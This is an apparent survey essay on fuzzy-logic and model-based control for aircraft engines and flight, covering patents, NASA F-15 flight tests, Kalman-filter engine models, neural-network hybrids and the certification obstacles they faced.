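If one P makes every term in the sum negative, V falls for any set of weights, even if the weights change from moment to moment. In the example above, we can replace the 10 in both matrices with a number c and try V = x₁² + x₂². Both controllers then give dV/dt = −2x₁² + 2c·x₁x₂ − 2x₂², which is always negative if c is between −2 and 2. Every blend is therefore stable in that range. Above c = 2 the half-and-half mixture is unstable, so no suitable P exists.

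*A Survey of Stability of Fuzzy Logic Control with Aerospace Applications* (Giron-Sierra and Ortega, 2002) credits this common-matrix test to work by Tanaka and Sugeno in 1992. Later researchers turned the search for P into a set of matrix inequalities that a computer can solve. The engineer first has to describe the engine as a blend of linear models, one for each region of operation. With r models and a controller for each, the standard version of the test requires checking r(r+1)/2 combinations, or 300 for 24 models. Failing to find a P doesn't prove that the controller is unstable. Some researchers therefore let P vary from region to region, which makes a solution easier to find.

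Other tests treat the fuzzy controller as a fixed curve inside an otherwise linear loop. For the circle criterion, the engineer finds two straight lines, k₁e and k₂e, that enclose the controller's output for every error e. The criterion gives a condition on the rest of the loop that guarantees stability for any curve between those lines. Because it allows for the worst such curve, a controller that would work well can fail the test. Popov's criterion is usually less strict. The describing function is less strict still. It keeps only the main sine component of the controller's response to a sine wave. This approximation is useful for predicting oscillations, but it does not prove stability.

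Newer formal methods use a satisfiability solver, a program that either finds numbers that meet a set of conditions or proves that none exist. An engineer can ask it for two throttle positions where the higher one gives less fuel. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the result holds for every throttle position, which testing cannot establish. The engineer can also ask for a state in which V fails to fall. The computation grows quickly with the number of inputs and rules. A stability proof also applies only to the engine model the engineer supplied.

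The simplest fuzzy controllers need no solver, because they interpolate like a gain schedule as long as the rule strengths are products. Between four neighbouring rules with outputs K₁ to K₄, the slope in the throttle direction is

(1 − b)(K₂ − K₁) + b(K₄ − K₃)

where b runs from 0 to 1. The slope cannot be negative if K₂ is at least K₁ and K₄ is at least K₃. An engineer can therefore prove that fuel never falls as the throttle moves forward by comparing neighbouring entries in the rule table. That would help with the FAA's expectation that thrust should always rise with the throttle, although the engine's own response would still need testing.

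### Pratt & Whitney's selection logic

Pratt & Whitney worked on the same part of the controller as Chiang, the logic that selects among competing fuel commands. In *Fuzzy Fuel Flow Selection Logic*, which they had presented in Munich in May 2000, Martucci and Volponi (2003) described the usual cascade of minimum and maximum gates as very simplistic. Engineers often had to retune the individual loops to compensate for it.

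The US patent *Fuzzy logic based fuel flow selection system* details what appears to be the same design. The application dates from August 1999, two months before the journal received the paper. Most of the earlier patents it lists belonged to United Technologies, then Pratt & Whitney's parent company, but it also lists the patent by Bonissone and colleagues at General Electric.

Engineers design the loop that holds a shaft speed to be cautious and the loop that controls acceleration to be aggressive. The inventors objected that a minimum gate switches to the cautious loop too early, so the engine takes longer than necessary to reach its new speed. The fuzzy selector instead gives each loop a share of authority, and the shares add up to one. In the main example, the loops are the speed governor, the acceleration loop and the deceleration loop. The selector scales each loop's error to between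 −1 and 1 and sorts it into five categories, from large negative to large positive.

Each rule switches whole loops on or off. One rule gives the acceleration loop sole control when the speed error is large and positive and the acceleration error is small and negative. The controller blends the loops only when the errors lie between categories and several rules apply. Each loop's authority is then the usual fuzzy average of its settings, with on counted as 1 and off as 0.

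Suppose the rule for the acceleration loop holds to degree 0.7 and the rule that gives the governor sole control holds to degree 0.3. If the acceleration loop commands a fuel rate of 8 and the governor commands 5, the selector's output is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1. A minimum gate would output 5, so the engine accelerates harder for longer with this selector.

Pratt & Whitney's arrangement is safer than Chiang's because a limiter can have full control, whereas Chiang's acceleration limiter never had more than 60 per cent of the influence. But averaging is still a weakness in the overlaps. If the governor's demand had been 12, the output would have been 9.2, above the acceleration loop's limit of 8.

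The patent supports its claim of a faster response with simple plots of shaft speed and mentions no engine test. The phrase "a real time embedded" FADEC in the paper's full title describes the computer the engineers designed the logic for, and is not evidence that an engine with this logic flew or entered service.

### Fuzzy starting logic on real engines

AlliedSignal has the clearest record of running fuzzy rules on real turbine engines, but only during starts. The engines' pressure sensors are most accurate near full power. An error of 2 pounds per square inch is half a per cent of a 400-pound reading, but about 14 per cent of atmospheric pressure. Fuel flow during a start is therefore imprecise, so some engines start too hot or too slowly. Hot starts shorten the life of the turbine blades, and a slow start may lead a pilot to abandon a flight when nothing is wrong with the aircraft.

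*Fuzzy start logic for jet engines* (Ling and Vaidyanathan, 1998) describes a controller that uses nine rules to correct the fuel flow while the engine starts. It compares the turbine's exit temperature and the compressor's acceleration with targets for the current speed. Each error can be negative, near zero or positive, and each of the nine combinations has a rule. For example, if the engine is too cool and accelerating too slowly, the rule adds a lot of fuel. If it is too hot and accelerating too slowly, the starter motor is probably weak, and the rule cuts the fuel because temperature matters more than acceleration.

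The controller keeps these rules as look-up tables, and the output multiplies the normal fuel command. For an engine slightly too cool but accelerating slightly too fast, the table gives 0.976, a cut of 2.4 per cent. Further tables change the importance of the two errors as the compressor speeds up. The inventors compared starts with and without the fuzzy correction, using starters of different strengths:

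| Result over all tests | Without fuzzy correction | With fuzzy correction |
|---|---|---|
| Spread in starting time | About 6 seconds | About 3 seconds |
| Spread in peak exit temperature | 366°F | 144°F |
| Highest exit temperature | 1,523°F | 1,494°F |

The patent does not give the number of starts, so the reliability of these differences is hard to judge. A separate governor also capped the temperature, and the inventors think that without it the engines lacking fuzzy correction would have run even hotter. The fuzzy rules therefore had a narrow task within a conventional limit, and a poor correction is less dangerous during a ground start than in flight.

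Results were less favourable for piston engines. *Fuzzy Control System for Aircraft Diesel Engines* describes test-bed trials of fuzzy injection control. The controller adjusted the injection when something began to go wrong, such as the fuel overheating. In near-normal conditions it was less effective than a conventional controller, and maximum power fell slightly.

### One set of rules for two light aircraft

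The appeal of fuzzy logic in flight control was a controller that could move from one aircraft to another without retuning. Duerksen (1996), in *Fuzzy Logic Decoupled Longitudinal Control for General Aviation Airplanes*, started from the observation that an experienced pilot can usually fly an unfamiliar aeroplane on the first attempt. If pilots rely on a general set of rules, a computer might be able to use the same rules.

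Duerksen, an airline-qualified pilot and instrument instructor, wrote one fuzzy controller for the elevator and another for the throttle. The pilot commands a flight path angle and an airspeed, and each controller uses the error in one of these and how fast that error is changing. Duerksen tested the controllers in simulations of a 16,000-pound Beechjet business jet and a 2,500-pound, six-seat piston aircraft. They were identical for both aircraft except for limits specific to each, such as maximum airspeed, and received no information about flap or landing gear position.

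The rules were harder to write than Duerksen expected because much of a pilot's skill is trained reflex. An early throttle controller worked on the piston aircraft but made the jet oscillate in some conditions, because a jet engine takes several seconds to settle after a change of power. Duerksen added a circuit that monitors the aircraft's acceleration and delays the next throttle movement until the engine has nearly settled. Another circuit reduces the controller's response in turbulence. The finished system was therefore partly adaptive, and its success on two aircraft depended on these circuits as well as the fuzzy rules.

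The simulated flights included climbs, approaches, overspeeds and near-stalls. In one test, Duerksen commanded the jet to fly level at a speed too low for level flight. When its angle to the airflow reached the 12-degree limit, the protection system lowered the nose and applied full power, and the angle oscillated around the limit as the jet descended. The jet never stalled, because its actual stall angle was 20 degrees, but Duerksen concluded that the elevator controller might need an adaptive circuit as well.

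Duerksen judged stability only from recordings of these flights, because the usual linear methods did not apply. The study did not cover turns, take-off or landing, and left flight tests for later. In *A Fuzzy Logic Autopilot Development for a Light Twin Engine Aircraft*, Ceruti, Rossi and Saggiani also tested only in a simulator, where their fuzzy autopilot flew a Piper PA-30 on instrument approaches down to the flare before touchdown. Duerksen cites earlier work on an unmanned helicopter with fuzzy controllers for navigation and attitude, which a pilot commanded by radio with instructions such as "hover" and "turn left".

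### The FAA's simulator trial

The FAA later tested Duerksen's control code with people at the controls. For *Applying Performance-Controlled Systems, Fuzzy Logic, and Fly-By-Wire Controls to General Aviation*, Beringer (2002) recruited 24 participants: six experienced pilots, six pilots with few hours, six student pilots and six people who had never flown. Each flew a simulated Piper Malibu twice, once with a normal yoke and power levers and once with the fuzzy system. They had no hands-on training because half of the design's purpose was to see how quickly people could learn.

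With the fuzzy system, participants used a side-stick to command turn rate, climb or descent rate, and airspeed. The participants followed a path on the display from take-off to landing, which took 15 to 17 minutes. All four groups flew more accurately with the fuzzy system. The reductions in vertical and sideways error were statistically significant (p < 0.0005 and p < 0.001), and much of the improvement came in the turns. Participants also rated the fuzzy system as requiring less effort. Their main complaint was having to hold the stick deflected during long climbs and descents.

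Beringer counted stick and yoke movements for one person from each group. The non-pilot averaged 19.6 roll movements per 30-second sample with the yoke and 6.3 with the fuzzy system. Beringer had expected at least a two-to-one reduction because a pilot moves a yoke once to start banking and again to stop, whereas the side-stick needs one movement to the desired turn rate.

The comparison does not show how much fuzzy logic contributed, because the fuzzy system differed from the yoke both in what the stick commanded and in how the computer carried out the command. Earlier performance-control systems, which Beringer describes without mentioning fuzzy logic, had also reduced errors and workload. In Stewart's 1994 simulator study, for example, three pilots and seven non-pilots controlled altitude, airspeed and sideways position better with such a system. To measure the contribution of fuzzy logic,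 the FAA would have needed a third set of flights with the same side-stick and a conventional controller.

Beringer reports that one of the earlier systems, a performance-control system that researchers installed in a Twin Bonanza in the 1970s, was certified for normal flight operations with few procedural restrictions. For the fuzzy version, he listed reliability and the need for affordable, certifiable computers and actuators among the problems still to solve. If pilots learn only the simplified controls, the system has to be extremely reliable, because they could not fly the aircraft without it. A mechanical backup would ease that requirement, but pilots would then have to train on both systems, and the simplified controls were meant to reduce training.

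### The service and certification record

No fuzzy controller in a certified engine or aircraft has come to light in the published record. These are the furthest documented tests of the main designs:

| Design | Furthest documented test |
|---|---|
| Chiang's selector for the LV100 | Real-time engine simulation |
| SNECMA's blend for the M88-2 | Linear engine models |
| Fuel selector in *Fuzzy logic based fuel flow selection system* | Plots of shaft speed, with no engine test |
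| Starting logic of Ling and Vaidyanathan | Starts of real turbine engines |
| Flight controls of Duerksen | FAA simulator trial with 24 participants |

A certified fuzzy controller could still exist. The public data sheet for a certified engine lists its ratings and limits but not its control logic, most of which manufacturers keep confidential. A compiled fuzzy table also looks much like any other table, so the certification documents might not use the word "fuzzy". AlliedSignal's engine-starting logic is the most plausible candidate because it was already in tables and had worked on engines, but the patent does not name an engine that used it in service.

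Specialists' opinions suggest that fuzzy control had not gained general acceptance. A NASA survey of 2005 still described fuzzy limit logic as preliminary work, thirteen years after Chiang's thesis and five after Pratt & Whitney's presentation. Giron-Sierra and Ortega, whose survey came out of a European Space Agency project, noted a reluctance to use fuzzy control in aerospace because of doubts about stability. Chipperfield, Bica and Fleming (2002), in *Fuzzy Scheduling Control of a Gas Turbine Aero-Engine*, wrote that fuzzy control lacked formal guarantees of stability, performance and robustness. They considered this a particular problem in flight control because certification standards are strict.

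These accounts of why fuzzy control was slow to spread come from researchers, and none cites a case of a regulator rejecting a fuzzy controller. Industry also did not always treat fuzzy logic as more mature than neural networks. Officials at Lucas, a maker of engine controls, wanted to move processing from the central engine computer to the sensors. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *New engine controls studied for new fighter* listed both fuzzy logic and neural networks as emerging technologies that Lucas would need to develop first. The evidence that engine control accepted fuzzy logic therefore consists of patents, simulations and some engine starts, and includes no certified controller.

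### Readable rules and tuned rules

Supporters of fuzzy systems now emphasise that people can read the rules. In *Optimal Take-off under Fuzzy Clearances*, Henry, Tsai and Cohen (2026) chose fuzzy rules for a system to steer unmanned aircraft around obstacles during take-off because, they argue, such rules are transparent, explainable and directly traceable to regulations. One rule, for example, puts a 5,556-metre exclusion zone around any other air vehicle, which is the required horizontal separation of three nautical miles. A reviewer can easily check that number against the regulation, whereas no single weight in a neural network has such a clear source.

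Only some of the rules have that kind of source. For a small bird or flock, the exclusion radius is 2.5 times its size plus 100 metres, and Henry and colleagues do not trace this formula to a regulation. Their urgency rules contain similar choices. At medium distances, each of the four rules makes an obstacle more urgent as it gets farther away, which seems backwards. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that the system's decision to activate an obstacle does not vary consistently in one direction, and they plan to correct this. A reader can find such a problem in the printed rules, which is an advantage over a neural network.

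The rules were readable, but the system as a whole still did not work. In the simulations the penalty for approaching an obstacle was always zero, so the aircraft flew the same path wherever the obstacles went. Henry and colleagues attribute this to an incompatibility between two software packages, which a certifier who reviewed only the rules would have missed.

Henry and colleagues plan to adjust the category boundaries with a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of numbers, keeps the best and combines them into new ones. This would improve performance but weaken the argument that the rules are readable, because a rule might still say "if the obstacle is close, activate the constraint", but the algorithm would have set the boundaries of "close".

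Chipperfield and colleagues had already used this approach on a model of the Rolls-Royce Spey engine. They replaced its five schedules with fuzzy versions, covering the fuel gains, the nozzle gains and the angle of the inlet vanes. The fuzzy schedules had 33 membership functions, 18 rules and ten scaling factors in total. The team designed the structure by hand and used a genetic algorithm to tune the numbers against nine objectives, including thrust, turbine temperature and stall margin. Some objectives conflict, so the algorithm produced a range of controllers for the engineer to choose from.

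The tuned controller is still much easier to inspect than a large neural network. Each schedule turns one measured quantity into one setting, so an engineer can draw it as a curve and check all of it, and the curves need not change after delivery. However, the tuned version no longer has a separate reason for each number. The numbers were chosen because they scored well on a simulated Spey, so an error in the simulation can pass into the controller without looking like an error in the rules.

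Fuzzy controllers become harder to understand as their rule bases grow. Giron-Sierra and Ortega note that fuzzy logic can approximate any function, and they describe "neuro-fuzzy" systems that engineers train as they would a neural network. A system with thousands of trained rules may be no easier to understand than a network of similar size. Even if its rules kept their if-then form, it would have much in common with the trained models that the European regulator EASA addresses in its guidance on machine learning.

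## Engine models that adjust themselves in flight

Fuzzy selectors changed how an engine computer chooses among fuel commands. Other engineers tried to give the computer better information by running a model of the engine on board and adjusting it in flight until it matched the real engine. The model's settings change in operation, as an adaptive controller's do, but the model can have anything from no authority over the fuel to complete authority. The amount of authority engineers gave the model mattered a good deal for whether it reached service.

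### Why a controller needs a model

A FADEC has to deliver thrust and prevent stalls without measuring thrust or how close the engine is to stalling. According to Garg, a typical engine has only six or seven control sensors. They measure the two shaft speeds, the pressure and temperature at two or three places, and the exhaust temperature. Heat and vibration limit which other sensors engineers can install.

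Engines also wear. The gaps between the turbine blades and their casing widen, so hot gas leaks past the blades and the exhaust gets hotter. Designers of conventional controllers leave enough margin for a worn engine in disturbed air, so a new engine in smooth cruise has more than it needs. Engine companies estimated that safely reducing the stall margin in calm conditions could cut the fuel burned per unit of thrust by 2 per cent or more.

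### How the model follows the engine

Armstrong and Simon, in *Constructing an Efficient Self-Tuning Aircraft Engine Model*, describe how to build such a model. They start with a detailed simulation of an engine type and calculate its steady running condition at a grid of altitudes, Mach numbers and fan speeds. At each point they also change one variable at a time by a small amount and record the effect. The results give a set of linear equations for small departures (Δ) from the steady condition:

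Δy = CΔx + DΔu + MΔh

Δz = FΔx + GΔu + NΔh

Here x contains the engine's internal states, such as shaft speeds, and u contains the actuator commands, such as fuel flow. The sensor readings are in y, and z contains quantities that no sensor measures, such as thrust. The health parameters h describe the efficiency and airflow capacity of each compressor and turbine. The other letters are tables of numbers, which the computer interpolates in flight much as it would a gain schedule.

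The computer then repeats five steps:

1. It reads the sensors and actuators and looks up the tables for the current flight condition.
2. The model predicts what the sensors should read.
3. The computer subtracts the predictions from the real readings.
4. A tracking filter uses the differences to adjust the model's states and a few health settings, called tuning parameters.
5. The adjusted model calculates thrust, stall margin and other unmeasured quantities for the controller or the maintenance staff.

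The tracking filter is usually a Kalman filter, a formula that weighs a prediction against a measurement according to how uncertain each one is. A case with one sensor and one tuning parameter shows the arithmetic. Let q be the change in turbine efficiency, in percentage points. Suppose that at the present fuel flow the model gives an exhaust temperature of 600 − 8q °C and a thrust of 20,000 + 150q pounds. (All these numbers are invented.) The current estimate of q is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its variance P is 0.25. The sensor's random error has a standard deviation of 4 degrees, so its variance R is 16. With H = −8 for the effect of q on temperature, the filter's gain is

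K = PH / (H²P + R) = 0.25 × (−8) / (16 + 16) = −0.0625

The sensor reads 612 °C, which is 12 degrees above the prediction. The new estimate is

q = 0 + (−0.0625) × 12 = −0.75

The thrust estimate falls from 20,000 to about 19,888 pounds, and the predicted temperature rises to 606 °C. The filter moves the prediction halfway to the reading because the uncertainty in the efficiency and the noise in the sensor contribute equally to the expected error. If the sensor keeps reading 612 °C and the gain stays the same, the gap halves at each step and q settles at −1.5. A real filter normally moves much more slowly, since engines wear over many flights.

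Armstrong and Simon calculate the gains before flight and store one set for each operating point, so only the estimates change in flight. A certifier could therefore inspect every gain and table in advance, and could ask for limits on how much q may change.

The filter cannot distinguish a worn turbine from a faulty temperature sensor. If the turbine is in perfect condition but the sensor reads 12 degrees too high, q still settles at −1.5 and the thrust estimate at 19,775 pounds. A controller that regulated the estimated thrust would then add fuel to a healthy engine.

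A related difficulty is that engines usually have more health parameters than sensors. Suppose each lost point of compressor efficiency raises the exhaust temperature by 6 degrees and reduces thrust by 100 pounds, while each lost point in the turbine raises it by 8 degrees and reduces thrust by 150 pounds. Then 12 extra degrees could mean 2 lost points in the compressor, with a thrust loss of 200 pounds, or 1.5 in the turbine, with a loss of 225 pounds. Engineers can adjust only some of the health parameters and hold the rest constant, but the filter then attributes wear in the fixed ones to the wrong components. NASA researchers instead adjusted weighted combinations of all the parameters, chosen to minimise the error in quantities such as thrust. In simulation this gave much better thrust estimates, though a combination no longer corresponds to one physical part.

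### The performance seeking flights

NASA, McDonnell Douglas and Pratt & Whitney tested a self-adjusting model on an F-15 research aircraft in a programme called performance seeking control. They made 34 subsonic test flights over ten months in 1990 and 1991, then flew supersonic tests over two months in 1992.

A Kalman filter estimated five health parameters: the efficiencies of the two turbines, the airflow through the fan and the high-pressure compressor, and the effective area of the high-pressure turbine. An optimiser then searched the adjusted model for better settings by linear programming, a method for finding the best value of a linear formula within linear limits. The pilot could select minimum fuel, minimum turbine temperature or maximum thrust. Gilyard and Orme (1993), in *Performance Seeking Control*, reported these results:

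| Mode | Subsonic flight | Supersonic flight |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum fuel at constant thrust | Up to 2% less fuel | Almost 10% less fuel |
| Minimum temperature at constant thrust | Over 100°F cooler at high altitude | Cooler, partly because the aircraft had less drag |
| Maximum thrust | Up to 15% more thrust | Up to 10% more thrust |

The supersonic fuel saving was larger because the afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust, is only about a third as efficient as the engine's core. The optimiser got more thrust from the core and reduced the afterburner's fuel. At subsonic speeds it could save less. In one run at 45,000 feet, it closed the exhaust nozzle to its minimum area and opened a set of compressor vanes to their limit. Fuel consumption fell from about 0.99 to 0.97 pounds per hour for each pound of thrust, and the stall margin fell too.

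Thrust in these flights was calculated, so the fuel and thrust results depend partly on the model under test. The aircraft's acceleration provided an independent check. Conners's *Thrust Stand Evaluation of Engine Performance Improvement Algorithms in an F-15 Airplane* compared the model's estimates with thrust measured by load cells on the ground. The temperature reductions are firmer evidence, because the engine had a sensor for that temperature. They ranged from 45 to 80 degrees at 30,000 feet, but were little or nothing at 15,000 feet, where some runs were slightly hotter. A reduction of 70 degrees would double the turbine's life if temperature were the only cause of wear.

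The team also tested a badly worn engine, with perhaps five flight hours left. *Subsonic Flight Test Evaluation of a Performance Seeking Control Algorithm* (Gilyard and Orme, 1992) reports fuel savings similar to those of a refurbished engine, which suggests that the filter had adapted to the wear. Its thrust gains were smaller. At Mach 0.9 and 15,000 feet, the refurbished engine gained 15 per cent and the worn engine about half that, because the worn engine was already close to its temperature limit.

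### Limits on the optimiser

The engine controller stayed in place, with its normal feedback loops unchanged. In subsonic flight, the optimiser could only send it small corrections, or trims, to the fan speed target, the nozzle area and two sets of vanes. Before applying a trim, the controller checked that it would not break the limits on shaft speed, turbine temperature or combustor pressure. Separate supervisory logic could change the trims if the fan was at risk of stalling, and could suspend the optimiser during manoeuvres and return the engine to normal operation.

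Only one engine at a time used the system because the onboard computer could not handle two. This also meant that the pilot always had a standard engine. The clearance for these flights therefore covered a system with limited authority, a conventional controller beneath it and a second engine that it could not affect, whereas an airliner would have the same software on all its engines.

This protection was weakest for stall margin. The engine controller could check shaft speed and temperature against sensor readings, but no sensor measures stall margin, so the optimiser's limit on it relied on the model. Much of the performance gain came from using stall margin that the normal controller would have kept in reserve. An error in the model could therefore use more of that reserve than the engineers intended.

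Gilyard and Orme acknowledged this dependence. The model worked well because engineers had more than 15 years of experience with that family of engines. Sensor errors were harder to handle because the aircraft had too few sensors to identify them in flight. The team measured the main errors on the ground and entered corrections before flight, although these errors differ from engine to engine.

Their proposed successor would have measured performance directly. In a trial at Mach 1.25, they moved part of the engine inlet, let the tail rebalance the aircraft and recorded whether it sped up or slowed down. One position reduced drag by at least 800 pounds. Comparing settings this way cancels out a constant sensor error, but the system has to keep disturbing the aircraft to find the best setting. They considered adaptation safer in this role than in flight control because optimising performance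 is slow, whereas fast adaptation of a flight control loop can reduce its gain and phase margins.

### Models in production engines

By 2013, engine models were in service in a much more limited role. Garg reports that modern FADECs typically contain a basic engine model for checking sensors and actuators. If two temperature sensors read 700 and 730 °C, for instance, voting can't determine which is right, but a model that predicts 704 °C gives the computer a reason to use the first. The controller still acts on a real measurement, so a wrong prediction can at worst lead it to use the wrong sensor.

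In the 1980s, NASA engineers had tried to go further with a system that detected a failed sensor on an F100 engine and replaced its reading with the model's estimate. The system checked for sudden large errors and for slow drifts, which are harder to distinguish from real changes in the engine. In an altitude chamber, the engine ran over its full power range with an estimate replacing the reading from one failed sensor. Parts of the detection logic went into production FADECs, but the full system did not. Garg attributes this to the processing power the system needed and to certification issues with using a model's estimate of a sensor reading to control an engine.

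This is the clearest statement that certification held back this kind of technology, though Garg doesn't describe a particular regulator's decision. The system used a Kalman filter and a physical model, with no neural network. The difficulty came from replacing a measured value with a calculated one.

In another programme, NASA, Pratt & Whitney and their partners used pressure sensors at the front of an F-15's engine to estimate how uneven the incoming air was, and from that how much stall margin the engine needed. The system only made the estimates in the first flights, and the engine controller acted on them in later ones. The tests succeeded, and Garg considers that they greatly reduced the risk of moving the technology to other engines, though this does not show that any engine adopted it.

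The most ambitious use is direct thrust control, in which the controller regulates the model's thrust estimate instead of using fan speed or pressure ratio as a substitute for thrust. In NASA's simulation of a commercial turbofan, the thrust response under this method changed little as the engine wore, and much less than under conventional control.

| Role of the model's estimate | Furthest use reported by Garg or by Gilyard and Orme |
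|---|---|
| Help choose between disagreeing sensors | Production engines |
| Replace a failed sensor | F100 engine in an altitude chamber |
| Trim a conventional controller | F-15 flights, one engine at a time |
| Serve as the thrust measurement | Simulation |

### Pratt & Whitney's hybrid models

A physical model gradually stops matching the engines it was built for because manufacturers modify parts, cooling flows and vane schedules during an engine's production life (Volponi and Brotherton, 2008, *Empirical Tuning of an On-Board Gas Turbine Engine Model*). The filter then treats the difference between the old model and the new hardware as wear, so its estimates become misleading.

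Volponi, an engineer at Pratt & Whitney, and Brotherton, at Intelligent Automation, developed an enhanced version of the physical model STORM (self-tuning on-board real-time model). The enhanced version, eSTORM, adds a neural network trained on data to correct the physical model's errors in predicting the engine's behaviour. In the earlier example, suppose a new cooling arrangement accounts for 5 of the 12 extra degrees. A network that had learned this would add 5 degrees to the prediction, leaving a difference of 7 degrees as the input to the filter. The estimated loss of efficiency would then settle at about 0.9 points instead of 1.5.

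The accuracy of the correction depends on the training data. If engineers trained the network on an engine whose turbine had already deteriorated, the network could learn to treat the deterioration as normal, and the filter could then miss it. But the network's output is easy to check because it is in degrees or pounds per square inch. Engineers can cap the correction at a few degrees and set an alarm for when it reaches the cap. This is harder to do with a network that represents the whole engine.

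The hybrid was meant to monitor wear. The patent application *Empirical tuning of an on board real-time gas turbine engine model* (2008), assigned to Pratt & Whitney's parent company, describes a system for tracking the performance of engine components. Neither the application nor the paper establishes that the hybrid entered service, and neither describes the network controlling fuel flow. A production engine could still contain such a hybrid, since manufacturers publish little about their software. But an airline could use the model only to plan maintenance, so its use in service would not by itself show that a regulator had accepted a neural network for engine control.

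Other manufacturers have worked on similar combinations. *A Kalman Filter and Neural Network Hybrid Approach for Health Monitoring* (Thepaut, Razakarivony and colleagues, 2024), from Safran, describes work that also aimed to help maintenance staff. *Neural Network for Steady-State Performance Approximation* (Vandike and Dale, 2018), a General Electric patent application, describes a network trained to imitate a physics-based engine model. Engineers can compare such a network with the physics-based model at as many points as they like, but the network will also reproduce that model's mistakes.

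A self-adjusting model may also hide a fault by adjusting until it no longer shows. *Enhanced Engine Model for Control and Health Monitoring* (2025), a patent text reposted on longform.social, describes a system with two models. One uses continuous feedback to adjust itself and estimate engine parameters. The other, used for fault detection, runs without that feedback and changes only under selected conditions.

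### Cost, complexity and reliability

The 2005 NASA survey that called fuzzy limit logic preliminary also offered an explanation of why so little advanced control had reached engines. A new technology had to bring enough benefit to justify installing it, and added complexity was seen as reducing reliability.

The subsonic F-15 results show how demanding the first condition is. A 2 per cent saving on an engine that burns 3,000 pounds of fuel an hour is 60 pounds an hour. That saving has to pay for developing the model, assuring its software, fitting a faster processor and updating the model whenever the engine changes. The allowance for failures is also small. If engines may lose thrust control no more than once in 100,000 hours, a new function that caused one such loss per million hours would use a tenth of the allowance.

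Other programmes fit the same explanation. In the early 1990s NASA designed a combined flight and engine controller for a jet that could land vertically. Pilots in a simulator successfully flew tasks from the transition between landing approach and hover, such as slowing down while following a set flight path, but industry reviewers thought the method too complex to apply. They did adopt some of its parts, including a technique for preventing integrator wind-up. Multivariable control, which had not seemed worth its complexity on the F100, later entered service on the F414 engine of the US Navy's F/A-18 in a small version with two inputs and two outputs. Garg attributes its limited use elsewhere to the different speeds of an engine's actuators, which let separate simple loops do nearly as well.

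Gilyard and Orme had given much the same explanation for flight control in 1993. Adaptive methods had not spread after early trials because conventional methods already gave satisfactory results, and engineers saw no reason to use more complicated ones to get similar results.

Added complexity can sometimes make an engine control system more reliable, however. Sensors are among its least reliable parts, so a model that identifies a faulty one can help. Sensor checking may have reached production, while the optimiser did not, because it addressed a known source of failures and needed little authority. Cost and reliability probably explain more of the slow adoption than any objection to neural networks, since most of the systems that stalled didn't use them. They don't explain all of it, given the certification issues Garg mentions with estimated sensor readings.

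### Learned models in recent research

Processing power has become less of an obstacle. Garg already considered on-board models practical in 2013, and much of the work with neural networks since then has tried to make detailed models fast enough to run in flight. In an earlier example, *A Gas Turbine Engine Model of Transient Operation Across the Flight Envelope* (Rezvani, Ozcan and colleagues, 2011) used neural networks to reproduce an engine's response to changes in power. The team, from Georgia Tech and Pratt & Whitney, described using the model on board as a possibility.

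In *Research on real-time improvement method of on-board physical mechanism model*, Liu, Sun and Li (2025) propose a neural network to speed up a physical model of a turboshaft engine. Such a model has to find pressures and flows that balance throughout the engine, usually by making a guess and improving it repeatedly. Certification would depend largely on where a network enters this calculation. If it only supplies the first guess, the computer can still check the final answer against the physical equations, but if it supplies the answer itself, any check has to come from somewhere else.

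*A hybrid onboard model for aero-engine direct thrust predictive control* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model intended for control. A deep neural network represents the strongly nonlinear part of the engine's behaviour, and other models represent steady and changing deviations from it. A predictive controller uses a model to predict the effects of possible commands over the next several steps and chooses the best. This gives the network far more influence than the one in eSTORM had. If the network's error made the thrust estimate 3 per cent too low, the controller would add fuel until the real thrust was about 3 per cent too high, unless a conventional limiter stopped it first.

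The 2025 and 2026 papers propose models, but neither shows that a learned model has controlled an engine in service. The documented tests on real engines, in the F100 altitude chamber and on the F-15, used physical models and Kalman filters.

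## NASA's first F-15 experiment with a pre-trained network

In the spring of 1999, NASA flew an F-15 whose flight controller relied on a neural network for its data about the aircraft. Engineers had trained the network beforehand, and its weights stayed fixed in flight. By 2003 they had added a second network that learned during flight, but they only recorded its corrections and never let them affect the control surfaces.

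### The project and its aircraft

NASA ran the Intelligent Flight Control System project with Phantom Works, Boeing's research division. *Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight-Control System* (Davidson, Bosworth and colleagues, 2003) describes three phases. The first was to produce a pre-trained network that stored the aircraft's characteristics, the second a network that could correct them in flight, and the third a controller that used the results. *System Identification via Artificial Neural Networks* (1997) records that a group at Washington University worked on the second phase. By 2002 the partners also included Georgia Tech, West Virginia University and the Institute for Software Research.

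NASA wanted to help pilots control and land an aircraft after a major failure or combat damage, according to its fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002). A controller designed for an intact aircraft can make the wrong corrections when a rudder jams or part of a wing is missing. The new software was meant to recognise such a change and adjust to it during the same flight. NASA hoped to try it next on a C-17 transport.

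The test aircraft, an NF-15B, differed a good deal from a production F-15. Williams-Hayes (2004), in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, describes its two canards (small wings ahead of the main wing), which were made from F-18 tail surfaces, and its engine nozzles, which could swivel but stayed straight in these tests. A four-channel fly-by-wire system moved the control surfaces.

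### From aircraft data to controller gains

The network supplied stability and control derivatives, which measure how strongly the aircraft responds to its own motion and to each control surface. For pitch, a simplified version of the standard formula is

Cm = Cm₀ + Cmα·α + Cmδ·δ

Cm is the moment that turns the nose up or down, in dimensionless form. The angle of attack α is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and δ is the deflection of the horizontal tail. A rise in α pushes the nose back down if the stability derivative Cmα is negative, but if it is positive, the nose keeps rising unless the controller intervenes. The control derivative Cmδ is the moment produced by one degree of tail deflection. The full formula also has terms for pitch rate and the canards.

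Hageman, Smith and Stachowiak (2003), in *Integration of Online Parameter Identification and Neural Network for In-Flight Adaptive Control*, explain that the network calculated 26 such derivatives from the flight condition and control-surface positions. Its training data came from wind-tunnel tests. Ordinary tables could have supplied the same numbers, but the network needed less memory.

The controller then used the derivatives to calculate its gains, by solving a Riccati equation. This equation finds the feedback gain that best balances two costs: the error in the aircraft's motion, and the control effort needed to remove it. Suppose a single error x changes at the rate ax + bu, where u is the control input, and the cost is the integral of x² + ru². The Riccati equation is

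2ap − b²p²/r + 1 = 0

and the best feedback is u = −kx, with k = bp/r. Solving for p gives

k = (a + √(a² + b²/r)) / b

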